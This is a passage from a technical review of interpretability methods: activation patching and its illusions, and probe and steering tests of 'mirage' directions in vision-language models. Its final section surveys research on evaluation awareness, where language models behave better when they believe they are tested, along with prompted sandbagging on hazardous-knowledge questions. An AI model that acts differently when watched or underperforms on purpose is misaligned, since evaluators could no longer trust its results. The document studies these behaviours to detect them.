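While the model answered 191 questions about small details in pictures, researchers set its latent tokens to zero, added noise to them, or replaced them with those from another question. None of these changes shifted accuracy by more than 4.2 percentage points, or eight questions. In one version, every change raised accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models largely bypass their latent tokens.

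The probe results are consistent with this. A linear probe on the activation that produces the answer predicted the correct answer with 49 to 69% accuracy. A probe on the latent tokens reached only 33 to 42%, close to the 37% that always choosing the most common letter would score.

However, overall accuracy would stay the same if swapping the latent tokens corrected 20 answers and spoiled 20 others. Counting changed answers would reveal this. The image tokens also remained available, so the models may have been able to recover the lost information from them. The test therefore shows that accuracy barely depends on the latent tokens, but individual answers could still depend on them.

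A corruption test for mirages would have the same weakness, because accuracy could stay unchanged while the model switched from guessing to reading the image.

### Patching a single direction

To test one direction, an experimenter can copy only the component along it. If v has length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h_target + [v·(h_source − h_target)]v

The swap leaves the part of the target run's activation that is orthogonal to v unchanged. If v is a mirage probe's direction, the source run could be one in which the model used the image, and the target run one in which it did not.

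Researchers also call activation patching an interchange intervention, especially when they compare the patched output with the prediction of a simple causal model. For example, if the causal model is "identify the colour, then name it" and v carries the colour, patching v from the yellow run should make the vision-language model output "yellow".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can supply the direction instead of a probe. It uses gradient descent to learn one or more directions along which patching makes the output match the causal model's prediction. But patching along a direction learned this way often changes the answer even if the model does not normally use that direction.

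### A patch that wakes an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. A mixture of two directions can look like a direction that the model uses. One of the two differs between the runs but has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but has the same value in both runs.

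Here is a version with three coordinates. Suppose that the lead of "yellow" over "blue" is

Δ = 2x₂ + 2x₃

The yellow run has the activation (2, 0, 1) and the blue run has (−2, 0, −1). The first coordinate tracks the colour, but the model does not use it. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is always 0. The model therefore gets the colour entirely from x₃, with Δ = 2 for the yellow banana and Δ = −2 for the blue one.

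We now patch from the yellow run into the blue run along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The yellow activation's component along v is larger by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the blue activation.

| Patched | Blue activation becomes | Δ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| x₃, which the model uses | (−2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| x₁, which nothing reads | (2, 0, −1) | −2 | 0 |
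| x₂, which is dormant | (−2, 0, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| v, a mixture of x₁ and x₂ | (0, 2, −1) | 2 | 1 |

The patch along v works as well as the patch along x₃, even though v is at right angles to x₃ and the model never used v to tell the colours apart. The difference in x₁ set the size of the patch, and half of the patch's change went into x₂, where it affected the answer.

A probe along v also separates the two colours perfectly. Projecting v out of both activations gives (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), so Δ is 0 in both runs and the answer no longer depends on the colour. Decoding, erasure and patching would therefore all suggest that the model uses v.

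Splitting v into its two parts reveals the problem, because patching x₁ or x₂ alone does nothing. In a real network, making this split requires knowing which directions can affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues show that this is possible for the activations inside an MLP, which reach the rest of the network only through one matrix, so any direction that the matrix maps to zero has no effect.

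They also found the problem in a real language model that had to complete a sentence with one of two names. DAS found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. A successful patch is not always an illusion, because they found another direction for the same information and confirmed it with further experiments. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

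### Disputes about learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves mention that the same mathematics can be described as two directions that both affect the output but normally cancel each other out. In the example above, these are v and u = (1, −1, 0)/√2. Patching u alone gives (0, −2, −1) and R = −1, which exactly offsets the effect of v.

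The two descriptions differ in whether v counts as part of the model's normal mechanism, but they predict the same outputs, so patching v cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many components would contain pairs of directions that cancel perfectly, so they call at least some of these results illusions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove more generally that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the example, v, u and x₃ have effects of 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole, but only if the rest has the opposite effect.

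Directions found by DAS often change the output more than replacing the entire activation does. In one test, a small language model completed a movie review with "terrible" or "great". The direction that DAS found in its final activation moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire activation did. The usual training objective causes this because it keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

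They recommend comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same site. This comparison would detect a direction with R = 3 but not the one in the example, where both patches have R = 1.

### Activations outside their normal range

The patched activation in the example is (0, 2, −1), but x₂ is 0 in every normal run. Although each copied value came from a real run, the model never produces this combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many kinds of intervention, and shows that such states can activate hidden circuits, which make a false hypothesis look correct.

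Pushing an activation outside its normal range can also be harmless. In the example, changing x₁ to 50 would put the activation far from any normal one, but the answer would stay the same because nothing downstream uses x₁. A much smaller change to x₂ would flip the answer. Distance from normal activations is a useful warning, but it can't show by itself whether an intervention is misleading.

An experimenter can check a patch along a mirage direction by comparing the patched activations with those from many ordinary runs, including at later layers. If the patched activations look unusual, a smaller change or a different pair of runs may keep them closer to normal. The location of the patch also matters. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not train their probes on activations inside an MLP, so their directions are less prone to the particular illusion that Makelov and colleagues found, but each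 could still combine a direction the model uses with one it doesn't.

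## Choosing what to measure when the output hides the behaviour

Ben-Levi and colleagues wrote that they could not use causal steering to verify their probes. Causal steering tests a direction by changing it and checking from the output whether the behaviour changes. They reasoned that when an image is present, no output, steered or unsteered, shows whether a mirage occurred.

The argument is correct for single outputs, since a model may answer "yes" to an X-ray with pneumonia both before and after an edit. But a mirage is a relation between runs, so an experimenter can erase the direction, show the model different images, and measure its image dependence as before. If image dependence changes more than it does under comparable edits, the direction affects whether the model uses images.

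Ben-Levi and colleagues had already produced their labels by comparing runs. They could have repeated the labelling with the direction erased and counted how many responses still qualified as mirages. This count would contain the same labelling errors, which arise when an image matches the model's guess. Showing the model a second image avoids these errors.

This kind of test measures how often a model follows its images, but it doesn't show whether an individual answer relied on the image. When the wording and the X-ray both support "yes", the model may be using either or both. The edit has to be the same for both images, because activations patched in from a run in which the model read the image can contain the answer. Erasing one fixed direction at every text position avoids this problem.

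### The paired-image test

Each question in the test needs two images that lead to different correct answers. For example, "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" could be paired with an X-ray that shows pneumonia and one that does not.

1. Run the unedited model on both images and count the pair as following the image if both answers are correct.
2. Repeat this with the mirage direction erased, and again with it added.
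3. Repeat both edits with random directions.

If the direction makes the model ignore images, erasing it should raise the share of pairs in which the model follows the image, and adding it should lower that share. Erasing or adding random directions should have little effect on it.

Some pairs will follow the image by luck. A model that flips a coin for each answer gets both right 25% of the time. It also gets both wrong 25% of the time, which gives a way to correct for luck. Let F be the share of pairs with two correct answers and R the share with two wrong ones. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies on the two sets of images, then

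F − R = A₁ + A₂ − 1

A pair adds 2 to the accuracy count if both answers are correct, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Subtracting 1 from each value gives +1, 0 and −1, so F − R = A₁ + A₂ − 1. On yes/no questions, a model that ignores its images has A₁ + A₂ = 1 on average, however it guesses, so its F − R averages zero.

The paired test needs both images. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) uses a related measure with one image per question. It takes the answer a model gives without the image as its prior, keeps the questions for which that prior is wrong, and counts how often the model gives the same answer with the image. This adapts the test to each model, which is useful because priors differ between models. But if erasing a direction just made a model say "no" more often, the model would abandon its prior of "yes" on healthy X-rays and appear to be reading them. In the paired test, it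 would say "no" to both X-rays, so the pair would not count as following the image.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes image pairs by flipping photographs horizontally for questions whose answer is "left" or "right", and keeps only the pairs where the model answers correctly for both images. This filter makes sense for tracing visual information, but it would remove every pair in which the model ignored the image. Flipping is also unsuitable for chest X-rays, because it puts the heart on the wrong side.

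A model shown an edited image may respond to the changed content or to traces of the editing. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) deals with this by subtracting the error rate under a matched control condition that does not mislead the model. On two models, placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. X-rays from two different patients contain no such traces, but they differ in many other ways, so an experimenter would need a large and varied set.

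### Where to apply the edit

The timing of the edit matters too. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from selected text positions to the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and measured how far accuracy fell on counting questions. When the model gave only a final answer, blocking the question positions lowered accuracy, but blocking the answer positions did not. When it reasoned step by step first, blocking the answer positions also lowered accuracy.

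They then used synthetic scenes in which the model had to count objects of a certain colour. Partway through the written reasoning, they replaced the cached information at the image tokens with that from a scene with a different count. When they did this before the model had written down the relevant colours, its answers shifted towards the other scene's count. They saw no such shift when they did it afterwards.

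The mirage probes' directions come from the response, so erasing a direction there may be too late if a model answers "yes" immediately. The experimenter should erase the direction from the question onwards, although a direction learned from response tokens may not have the same meaning there. If the model writes an explanation first, the edit has to be active before the model writes the findings.

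Osaka and colleagues also warn that unchanged accuracy does not show that a model ignores the image. Researchers can detect changes that cancel out in the average by recording the outcome of every pair, but they cannot tell from those outcomes whether other pathways have compensated for a blocked one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter runs the test on 200 pairs of X-rays with yes/no questions.

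| Condition | Follows the image | Same answer twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80 (40%) | 112 | 8 |
| Mirage direction erased | 130 (65%) | 62 | 8 |
| Random direction erased | 84 (42%) | 108 | 8 |
| Mirage direction added | 36 (18%) | 156 | 8 |
| Random direction added | 78 (39%) | 114 | 8 |

Because every condition uses the same 200 pairs, the uncertainty depends on how many pairs changed. If b pairs start to follow the image, c pairs stop, and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the change is

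√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that erasing the mirage direction makes 58 pairs start and 8 stop. The net change is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 18 to 32. If erasing the random direction makes 12 start and 8 stop, the net change is 2 points, with an interval from −2 to 6.

The most important comparison is between erasing the mirage direction and erasing a random one. If 56 pairs follow the image only with the mirage direction erased and 10 only with the random direction erased, the difference is 23 percentage points, with an interval from 16 to 30. This interval reflects the choice of questions but not the choice of random direction, so the experimenter should repeat the control with perhaps 20 random directions. The experimenter should also use a separate set of pairs to choose the layer and token positions.

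Ordinary accuracy would barely reflect this effect. Suppose that whenever the model gives the same answer twice, that answer is "yes". Its accuracy on diseased X-rays is then 96% both before and after the mirage direction is erased, so an experimenter who tested only those X-rays would see no change. Its accuracy on healthy X-rays rises from 40% to 65%, but on a benchmark where 90% of the X-rays show pneumonia, overall accuracy would rise only from 90.4% to 92.9%.

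The experimenter should also check whether the erasure damaged the model's medical knowledge by asking questions that need no image, such as whether pneumonia can cause a fever. A drop from 176 correct answers out of 200 to 174 would indicate little damage. If the score fell to 120, the model might be following its images more often only because it could no longer answer from knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues saw something similar when they removed a few attention heads and models relied on the pictured colour instead.

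If adding the direction makes the model's answers to a pair of X-rays stop following the images, those answers need to be checked for a mirage. In a mirage, the model should give both X-rays the answer it gives without an image. If it produces garbled text or unrelated answers instead, the edit has probably broken the model.

### Choosing a control that is hard to beat

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a real experiment with the same three conditions (no edit, fitted direction erased, random direction erased) on a behaviour visible in a language model's output. Without an edit, the behaviour occurred in 21 of 50 responses. Erasing the fitted direction reduced this to 9, and erasing a random one reduced it to 19. All 12 changes under the fitted direction went the same way, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 experiments. Erasing the random direction changed the wording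 of 42 responses but had little effect on the behaviour. A mirage experiment should also report how many responses the random erasure changes, because if it changes none, the comparison can't show whether the fitted direction affects the behaviour specifically or just disrupts the model more.

Even an active random control may be too weak. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four VLMs a screenshot and asked which of four regions contained a certain item. When a misleading sentence named an outdated location, models that had been right often switched to it. They found 16 directions that captured how this sentence typically changed the activation at the last token, compared with an irrelevant sentence. Subtracting a quarter of the change along these directions restored the correct answer in 60 of 66 cases.

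As a control, the researchers shuffled the pairs of misleading and irrelevant runs and refitted the directions. The new directions captured less of the change in fresh examples but restored 59 of 66 answers. To find out why, they split the new edits into two parts and scaled them to the same length. The part along the original directions restored 59 answers, while the part at right angles to them restored 20.

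So a worse-fitting set of directions can work just as well if the resulting edits point roughly the same way, and even edits that point elsewhere fixed almost a third of the errors. For mirages, erasing the direction for a question's predictability is therefore probably a more informative control than erasing random ones. (The edits by Gong and colleagues also depend on a reference run for each example, which would be a problem in a paired-image test.)

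As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the paired-image test on a mirage direction.

### The nearest existing experiment

*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) built steering vectors to control whether a VLM answers from an image or from memorised knowledge. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) extended this work with WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 examples in which the picture contradicts general knowledge. One picture shows the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. The researchers told six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families either to consider only the image or to ignore it. They then compared the probabilities of the image's answer ("desert") and the usual answer ("cityscape").

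The unedited models rarely obeyed both instructions for the same picture. After fine-tuning on one of the benchmark's five types of question, they did so much more often. The researchers used the fine-tuned models to find the layers where the choice was made, and then learned a single direction u there with distributed alignment search. Finally, they went back to the original models, left out the instructions, and set the component along u to a constant c:

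h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

One value of c was meant to make the model follow the image, and another to make it follow its prior. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Condition | Instruction in prompt | Correct when it should use the image | Correct when it should use the prior | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Yes | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |
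| Learned direction | No | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |

The formula for F − R also applies here, with two settings in place of two images. For the learned direction, F − R is 54.7 + 77.6 − 100 = 32.3 points. F is 37.7%, so R is about 5.4%, which means the direction moved the preference the wrong way in roughly one example in twenty. For the unedited models, F − R is 14.6 points and R is close to zero. Subtracting R reduces the direction's improvement in control from 23 points to about 18. This is still a substantial effect for one direction, and pair accuracy improved in all six models.

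In the control, random directions scored 5.9%, below the unedited models. The low score doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that an untuned direction disrupts the model, because directions with almost no effect could also produce it. The description of the control suggests that the random runs also left out the instructions. If so, the two runs for each picture differed only in the value of c, and a direction with no effect would give the same preference twice and score 0%.

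WhatIfVis is relevant to mirages because it shows that experimenters can measure a model's reliance on the image while editing its activations, and that an edit along one direction, u, can change that reliance. It does not test a direction from a mirage probe. Li and colleagues trained u to control whether a model relies on the image or its prior, and they do not claim that the original models already used u this way. They also did not erase u from the original models to test whether it was necessary.

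Another limitation is that the image always supports the unusual answer, so a setting that only suppressed the usual answer would raise the score as much as one that made the model read the picture. Testing the same setting on a picture of the Eiffel Tower in Paris would distinguish the two, because a model that follows the image should then answer "cityscape". Pair accuracy, a stricter score that requires the models to write out both answers correctly, still rose from 8.2% to 17.9%, which is some evidence that suppression is not the whole explanation.

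The study also suggests that a model can retain information it doesn't use. The researchers trained an image generator, on ordinary pictures only, to redraw pictures from three models' final-layer image tokens. They then gave the models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models almost never reported the number shown, but 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures had it. No later layer uses the final-layer tokens, so this doesn't show that the count was available where the answer was formed. But it does make it more plausible that an edit could get a model to use an image it had neglected.

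### Other readouts

Researchers call the quantity they measure to judge an intervention its readout. The paired-image test uses whole answers, which can miss small effects. In one of Wang and Xu's experiments, for example, a push raised the target letter's logit by 0.42 without changing any answer. To detect such effects in a mirage experiment, let L(V) be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" for image V, and compare

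D = L(diseased) − L(healthy)

If L is 4 for the diseased X-ray and 3 for the healthy one, D is 1. If erasing a direction changes these to 4.5 and 0.5, D rises to 4. The model still answers "yes" for both X-rays, but the X-ray now has much more influence on L. *Seeing is Believing* uses a related quantity, the change in log-odds when the image is added.

D also rises if an edit only makes the model more confident. Multiplying both original values by 4 gives 16 and 12, so D is again 4, although the model distinguishes the X-rays no better than before. The AUROC of L stays the same, because it depends only on how often a diseased X-ray gets a higher value than a healthy one.

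There is some evidence that steering can act this way. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. When the model initially gave the wrong answer more probability, the vector favoured that answer instead. An edit that strengthens whichever answer is already more likely could change D a great deal. But if the model always outputs its most likely answer, such an edit could not make more pairs follow the image, because the answers would stay in the same order.

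Another option is to measure the effect with a second probe at a later layer. If erasing the direction at layer 20 lowers the mirage score at layer 30, the edit has affected later processing. But a second probe trained on the same labels may have learned the same confound. If both probes partly detect how predictable a question is, the score could fall without any change in image use. Training the later probe on different labels, such as whether the answer changed between two images, would make it more independent. The results of Gong and colleagues also call for caution, because the directions that best described the internal change were hardly better at correcting the answers.

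Experimenters can also remove the image, which makes mirages visible in the output, and count how often the model reports that the image is missing. An edit that passes this test may improve only the model's ability to detect missing images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained a model to decline when the image was blank, but the model still answered almost all questions paired with the wrong image.

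The same edit to a model's activations can give very different results with blank and real images. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added directions for concepts such as "dog" to the activations of Gemma-3-27B. They told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought, then asked what it saw and what the thought was. The model named the concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 34.7% of cases when shown a grey image and 2.7% when shown a picture of an unrelated object.

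The same experiments show why the model's own report is a poor readout. When the question about injected thoughts came before the question about what was in the image, the success rate with the grey image fell from 34.7% to zero, even though the concept was injected in the same way. A later edit that made the model more likely to report injections raised the rate to 38.7%, so the information was still present in the model. If a model's answer denies that it ignored an image, the wording of the question may be the reason.

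Finally, researchers can train a model to have the behaviour. For example, they could teach a VLM to ignore the image whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. They would then know which answers were mirages, and could check whether a probe's direction controls them. But the training may create a mechanism that ordinary models lack, which may be one reason probes did poorly on the trained sandbagging and bias models discussed earlier. The results in WhatIfVis are more encouraging, because a direction learned in fine-tuned models also worked in the originals. However, that fine-tuning taught the models to follow explicit instructions, which is quite different from ignoring an image without showing it in the output.

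Of these readouts, D adds the most to the paired-image test, because it needs no extra runs and can detect changes that don't affect the answers. The others are better as supporting evidence, because each can improve even when the model treats real images the same way as before.

### Telling imagined images from textual shortcuts

A paired-image test would not distinguish the two kinds of mirage that Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise, because a model that answers from the wording and one that answers from an imagined X-ray will both ignore a change in the real X-ray. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the imagined content and check whether the answer changes too.

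Suppose that a model receives no image and one of two questions. Version A mentions a fever and a productive cough, and version B mentions a routine check-up. In this invented example, the model finds pneumonia in 90% of A runs and 30% of B runs. The wording might affect the answer directly, or it might lead the model to imagine a diseased X-ray, which then determines the answer. The experimenter copies only the component that represents the visual finding from A runs into B runs. If the rate in B rises to 75%, the share of the wording's effect that this component can carry is

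(0.75 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 75%

If the model answers from the wording alone, there is no imagined finding to copy, and the rate should stay near 30%.

The experimenter can look for this component in runs with real X-rays, by comparing diseased and healthy ones. Near the end of the prompt, however, the difference between them will largely reflect that the model is about to say "yes" or "no". A second question with the opposite answer solves this. For "Are the lungs clear?", pneumonia means "no". If the finding contributes f and the answer word contributes a, the two differences are

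d₁ = f + a and d₂ = f − a

and their average is f. Copying f from A to B should then make "yes" more likely for the pneumonia question and less likely for the question about clear lungs. A leftover answer-word component would push both towards the same word.

However, f may represent the diagnosis in the abstract. A model could infer from the symptoms that pneumonia is likely, without representing an image, and represent that conclusion the same way as a diagnosis from an X-ray. A better target is a detail that an image would show but the question does not suggest, such as which lung contains the opacity. The experimenter could take two no-image runs in which the model describes opacities on opposite sides, and swap the component that represents the side between them before the model starts to answer.

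| Edit in runs without an image | If the model imagines an X-ray | If it answers from the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the finding between versions A and B | The answer follows the copied finding | The answer stays the same, unless f includes an abstract diagnosis |
| Swap the side of the opacity | The description and related answers change sides together | No consistent change |
| Repeat with directions learned from text | Weaker effect where visual and textual representations differ | At least as strong as with visual directions |

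Related answers are worth measuring because an edit can make a model output "left" without changing anything else. The experimenter could ask whether the opacity is on the same side as the tip of the heart, which normally points left. An imagined opacity in the left lung should lead to "yes", even though neither the question nor the answer contains "left".

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed that planting visual content in a model can make it describe things that aren't there. They took directions from pictures of objects and added them at the image tokens of 108 photographs that did not contain those objects. With the edit at layer 21 of Gemma-3-27B, 87% of captions mentioned the planted object. None did with a random direction or no edit. Directions derived from text had no such effect when added at the image tokens of a grey image, so visual and textual representations can differ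 enough to separate the two hypotheses.

However, these experiments don't show that mirages arise in this way. The researchers chose and planted the content, so the same route may not explain errors that occur without an edit. The location also differs, because when the image comes before the question, a model has to use the text positions to represent any picture the question evokes. When the researchers added directions at the answer positions, at most 42% of captions mentioned the object, and only with a stronger push.

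An experiment meant to show that natural mirages depend on imagined content should copy a component no larger than the differences between ordinary runs without images, and include a control edit of the same size with the wrong content. *LIFE-VLR* (2026) used controls of this kind when it steered a model's internal reasoning towards information from the correct image. At every strength tested, this gave higher accuracy than steering in a random direction or towards information from a mismatched image.

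A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model may represent an imagined opacity differently from one it has seen, so a direction learned from real X-rays might miss it. The answer format can also hide an effect. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked whether the planted object was in the photograph, rather than for a caption, the rate of "yes" answers rose from 7% to only 12–19%, and unrelated or random directions had similar effects. An experiment on imagined X-rays that used only yes/no questions could therefore miss an effect that would be obvious in the model's descriptions.

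## Causal tests of evaluation awareness in language models

A language model may be aware that it is being evaluated without saying so. This matters because a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use makes safety evaluations misleading. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found cases of unspoken awareness while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They trained copies of the model to translate activations into text and back, and some translations indicated that the model believed it was in an evaluation when its output did not mention one.

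Evaluation awareness, like a mirage, may not be apparent from a single output. Researchers have already both probed and steered it, so their experiments show which problems are likely to arise in a causal test of a mirage direction. The experiments on open models described below used text prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about VLMs.

### An early attempt that mostly failed

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They computed difference-of-means directions from contrasting texts. For example, two texts asked whether the model knew it was being evaluated, but one answered "yes" and the other "no". The direction they chose separated test prompts from deployment prompts (prompts from ordinary use) with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length alone.

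They then tried to use such directions to undo sandbagging. On 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting the model to underperform cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. The table shows how much of this 43-point loss each intervention recovered and the implied accuracy.

| Intervention | Loss recovered | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along a probe direction | under 5% | under 18% |
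| Steering along the best SAE feature | 25% | 26% |
| Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt | 83% | 51% |

The added sentence worked, so the sandbagging responded to what the prompt said about the situation. The weak result for the probe directions therefore does not show that the model ignored whether it was in a test. Nguyen and colleagues steered at one layer with strengths of at most 1, which may have been too little. The result for SAE features is also hard to interpret, because a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, nearly as much as the best feature.

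### Representing, saying and steering

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) separately measured whether a model represents that it is in a test, whether it says so, and whether steering changes what it says. They took their directions from 16 pairs of nearly identical prompts. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

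At the best layer of each of six models, the direction distinguished prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the direction tended to rank real users' prompts as more test-like than the benchmark prompts.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 responses per model from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted this rating. Their Spearman rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was no better than that of random directions.

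A low correlation is partly a consequence of how rare the behaviour is. If a share p of responses gets a rating above 0, and the differences among those ratings are ignored, then

ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2·AUROC − 1)

For Qwen3-32B, p is 5.3%, so even a perfect ranking of the responses would give a correlation of only 0.39. Its actual value, 0.188, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 if the sign is the expected one. That is a moderately good classifier. But the best random direction reached 0.134, or an AUROC of 0.67, so the probe's advantage was small. (The random directions had ten tries at each layer and the probe had one, which favours them.)

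Steering had a much clearer effect. Heidari and colleagues scaled each direction to the average length of an activation and added it to one layer at a time in four of the models. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some pushes produced empty responses. Pushing the other way did not consistently lower the ratings, which is unsurprising because they were already close to zero.

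A direction can therefore make a model talk about tests even if it hardly predicts when the model does so on its own. However, the intervention was very large, and the outcome measured was talk about evaluation. A direction derived from the words "AI evaluator" might produce such talk without changing what the model believes about its situation. A task that does not ask about tests would be a better measure.

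Training also affected decoding and steering differently in the Olmo models. After supervised fine-tuning, the probe direction hardly changed (cosine similarities between later stages were at least 0.998), but steering became more effective in the 7-billion-parameter model as training continued. In the 32-billion-parameter model, steering was most effective before any fine-tuning, when the probe was least accurate.

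### One layer or three

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) probed about three dozen open models. The highest AUROC was 0.86, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B, but the average over that model's layers was 0.56. The signal was therefore either confined to a few layers or partly a product of picking the best one. Across models, probe performance was almost unrelated to how well a model could tell tests from real conversations when asked (ρ = −0.11).

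The researchers first steered at a single layer in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B, and measured how well the models told tests from real conversations. AUROC changed by at most 0.017. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B at layers 4, 9 and 15 together, and three tasks changed:

| Task | Measure | Learned vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling tests from real conversations | Change in AUROC | −0.123 | +0.009 |
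| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Change in attack success rate | +0.075 | −0.025 |
| Judging whether a prompt is from testing or deployment | Score (−0.05 without steering) | +0.945 | −0.235 |

Nayan and colleagues report that the model called every deployment prompt an evaluation, so its high score on the last task does not mean that its judgement improved.

Taken alone, the failed single-layer tests could mean that models encode the difference between tests and deployment without using it, or that the steering vectors did not capture that difference well. The vectors were differences of means. On reworded prompts, a logistic regression probe on Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of at least 0.98, while a difference-of-means probe stayed near chance.

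The strength of steering and the way its effect is measured also matter. Qwen3-8B hardly responded to single-layer steering in this study, but it responded more than any other model in the experiment by Heidari and colleagues, who also steered at one layer. They used a vector with the same norm as a whole activation and measured the effect by counting remarks about tests. Steering at three layers is therefore not always necessary. Nayan and colleagues did not compare one layer with three in the same model, so it is unclear whether Llama-3.1-8B would have responded to strong steering at one layer.

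### What a stronger push costs

Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector added at layer 4 is still there at layer 15 unless a later layer cancels it. After pushes at three layers, the stream at layer 15 is

h₁₅ + α(v₄ + v₉ + v₁₅) + r

where r is the change in what the layers in between compute. If the three vectors are equally long and point the same way, the direct part of the push is three times as long as a single push. The experiment therefore changed the number of layers and the total strength together. Adding the whole sum at layer 15 alone would separate them.

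A positive result from editing three layers shows that the edits together change behaviour, but not where the model reads the information, or whether the effect comes from the added vectors or from r. The edits also do some general damage. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 84.8% to 81.8% with the vectors added and to 82.9% with them subtracted.

More steering also makes random controls harder to beat. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B called a conversation an evaluation.

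| Steering | Real tests called tests | Real conversations called tests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 67.1% | 0.676 |
| Learned vectors, towards "evaluation" | 85.2% | 82.8% | 0.552 |
| Random vectors, same sign | 71.0% | 57.5% | 0.685 |
| Learned vectors, towards "deployment" | 51.8% | 46.3% | 0.601 |
| Random vectors, same sign | 84.9% | 78.6% | 0.608 |

The random vectors lowered AUROC almost as much as the learned ones when the push was towards "deployment", which contradicts the paper's statement that random controls reproduced none of the effects. The share of "evaluation" answers is better evidence here than AUROC, because only the learned vectors moved the answers the expected way in both cases, but random vectors still shifted that share by 6 to 12 points.

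On HarmBench, steering towards "evaluation" unexpectedly made the model comply with more harmful requests, and steering towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer. Yet when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models in the prompt that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell by 4.8 points. The direction may partly represent how artificial a situation seems, and a model may be more willing to help with a request that it takes to be hypothetical. If so, the steering does cause the change in compliance, but "evaluation awareness" is the wrong name for what the direction represents.

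### Tests or the format of tests

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined the same problem in probes. Many probes are trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, so they could succeed by detecting multiple-choice options. Devbunova therefore crossed format (benchmark or chat) with context (test or deployment). Some deployment prompts were real user requests that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and some test prompts were opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogues.

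A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B learned from only the usual two groups, while a paired probe learned from all four. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
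| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark format rather than formal language. It still classified almost all user requests as deployment when they were rewritten in an academic tone without that format.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying context, but the results would also fit a probe that recognises the datasets, because its training and test prompts came from the same four groups. The opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little evidence of a test, so a score of 100% on these lines more likely reflects their style or topic. Testing the probe on a dataset left out of its training would be a stricter check. Devbunova did not steer along either probe's direction.

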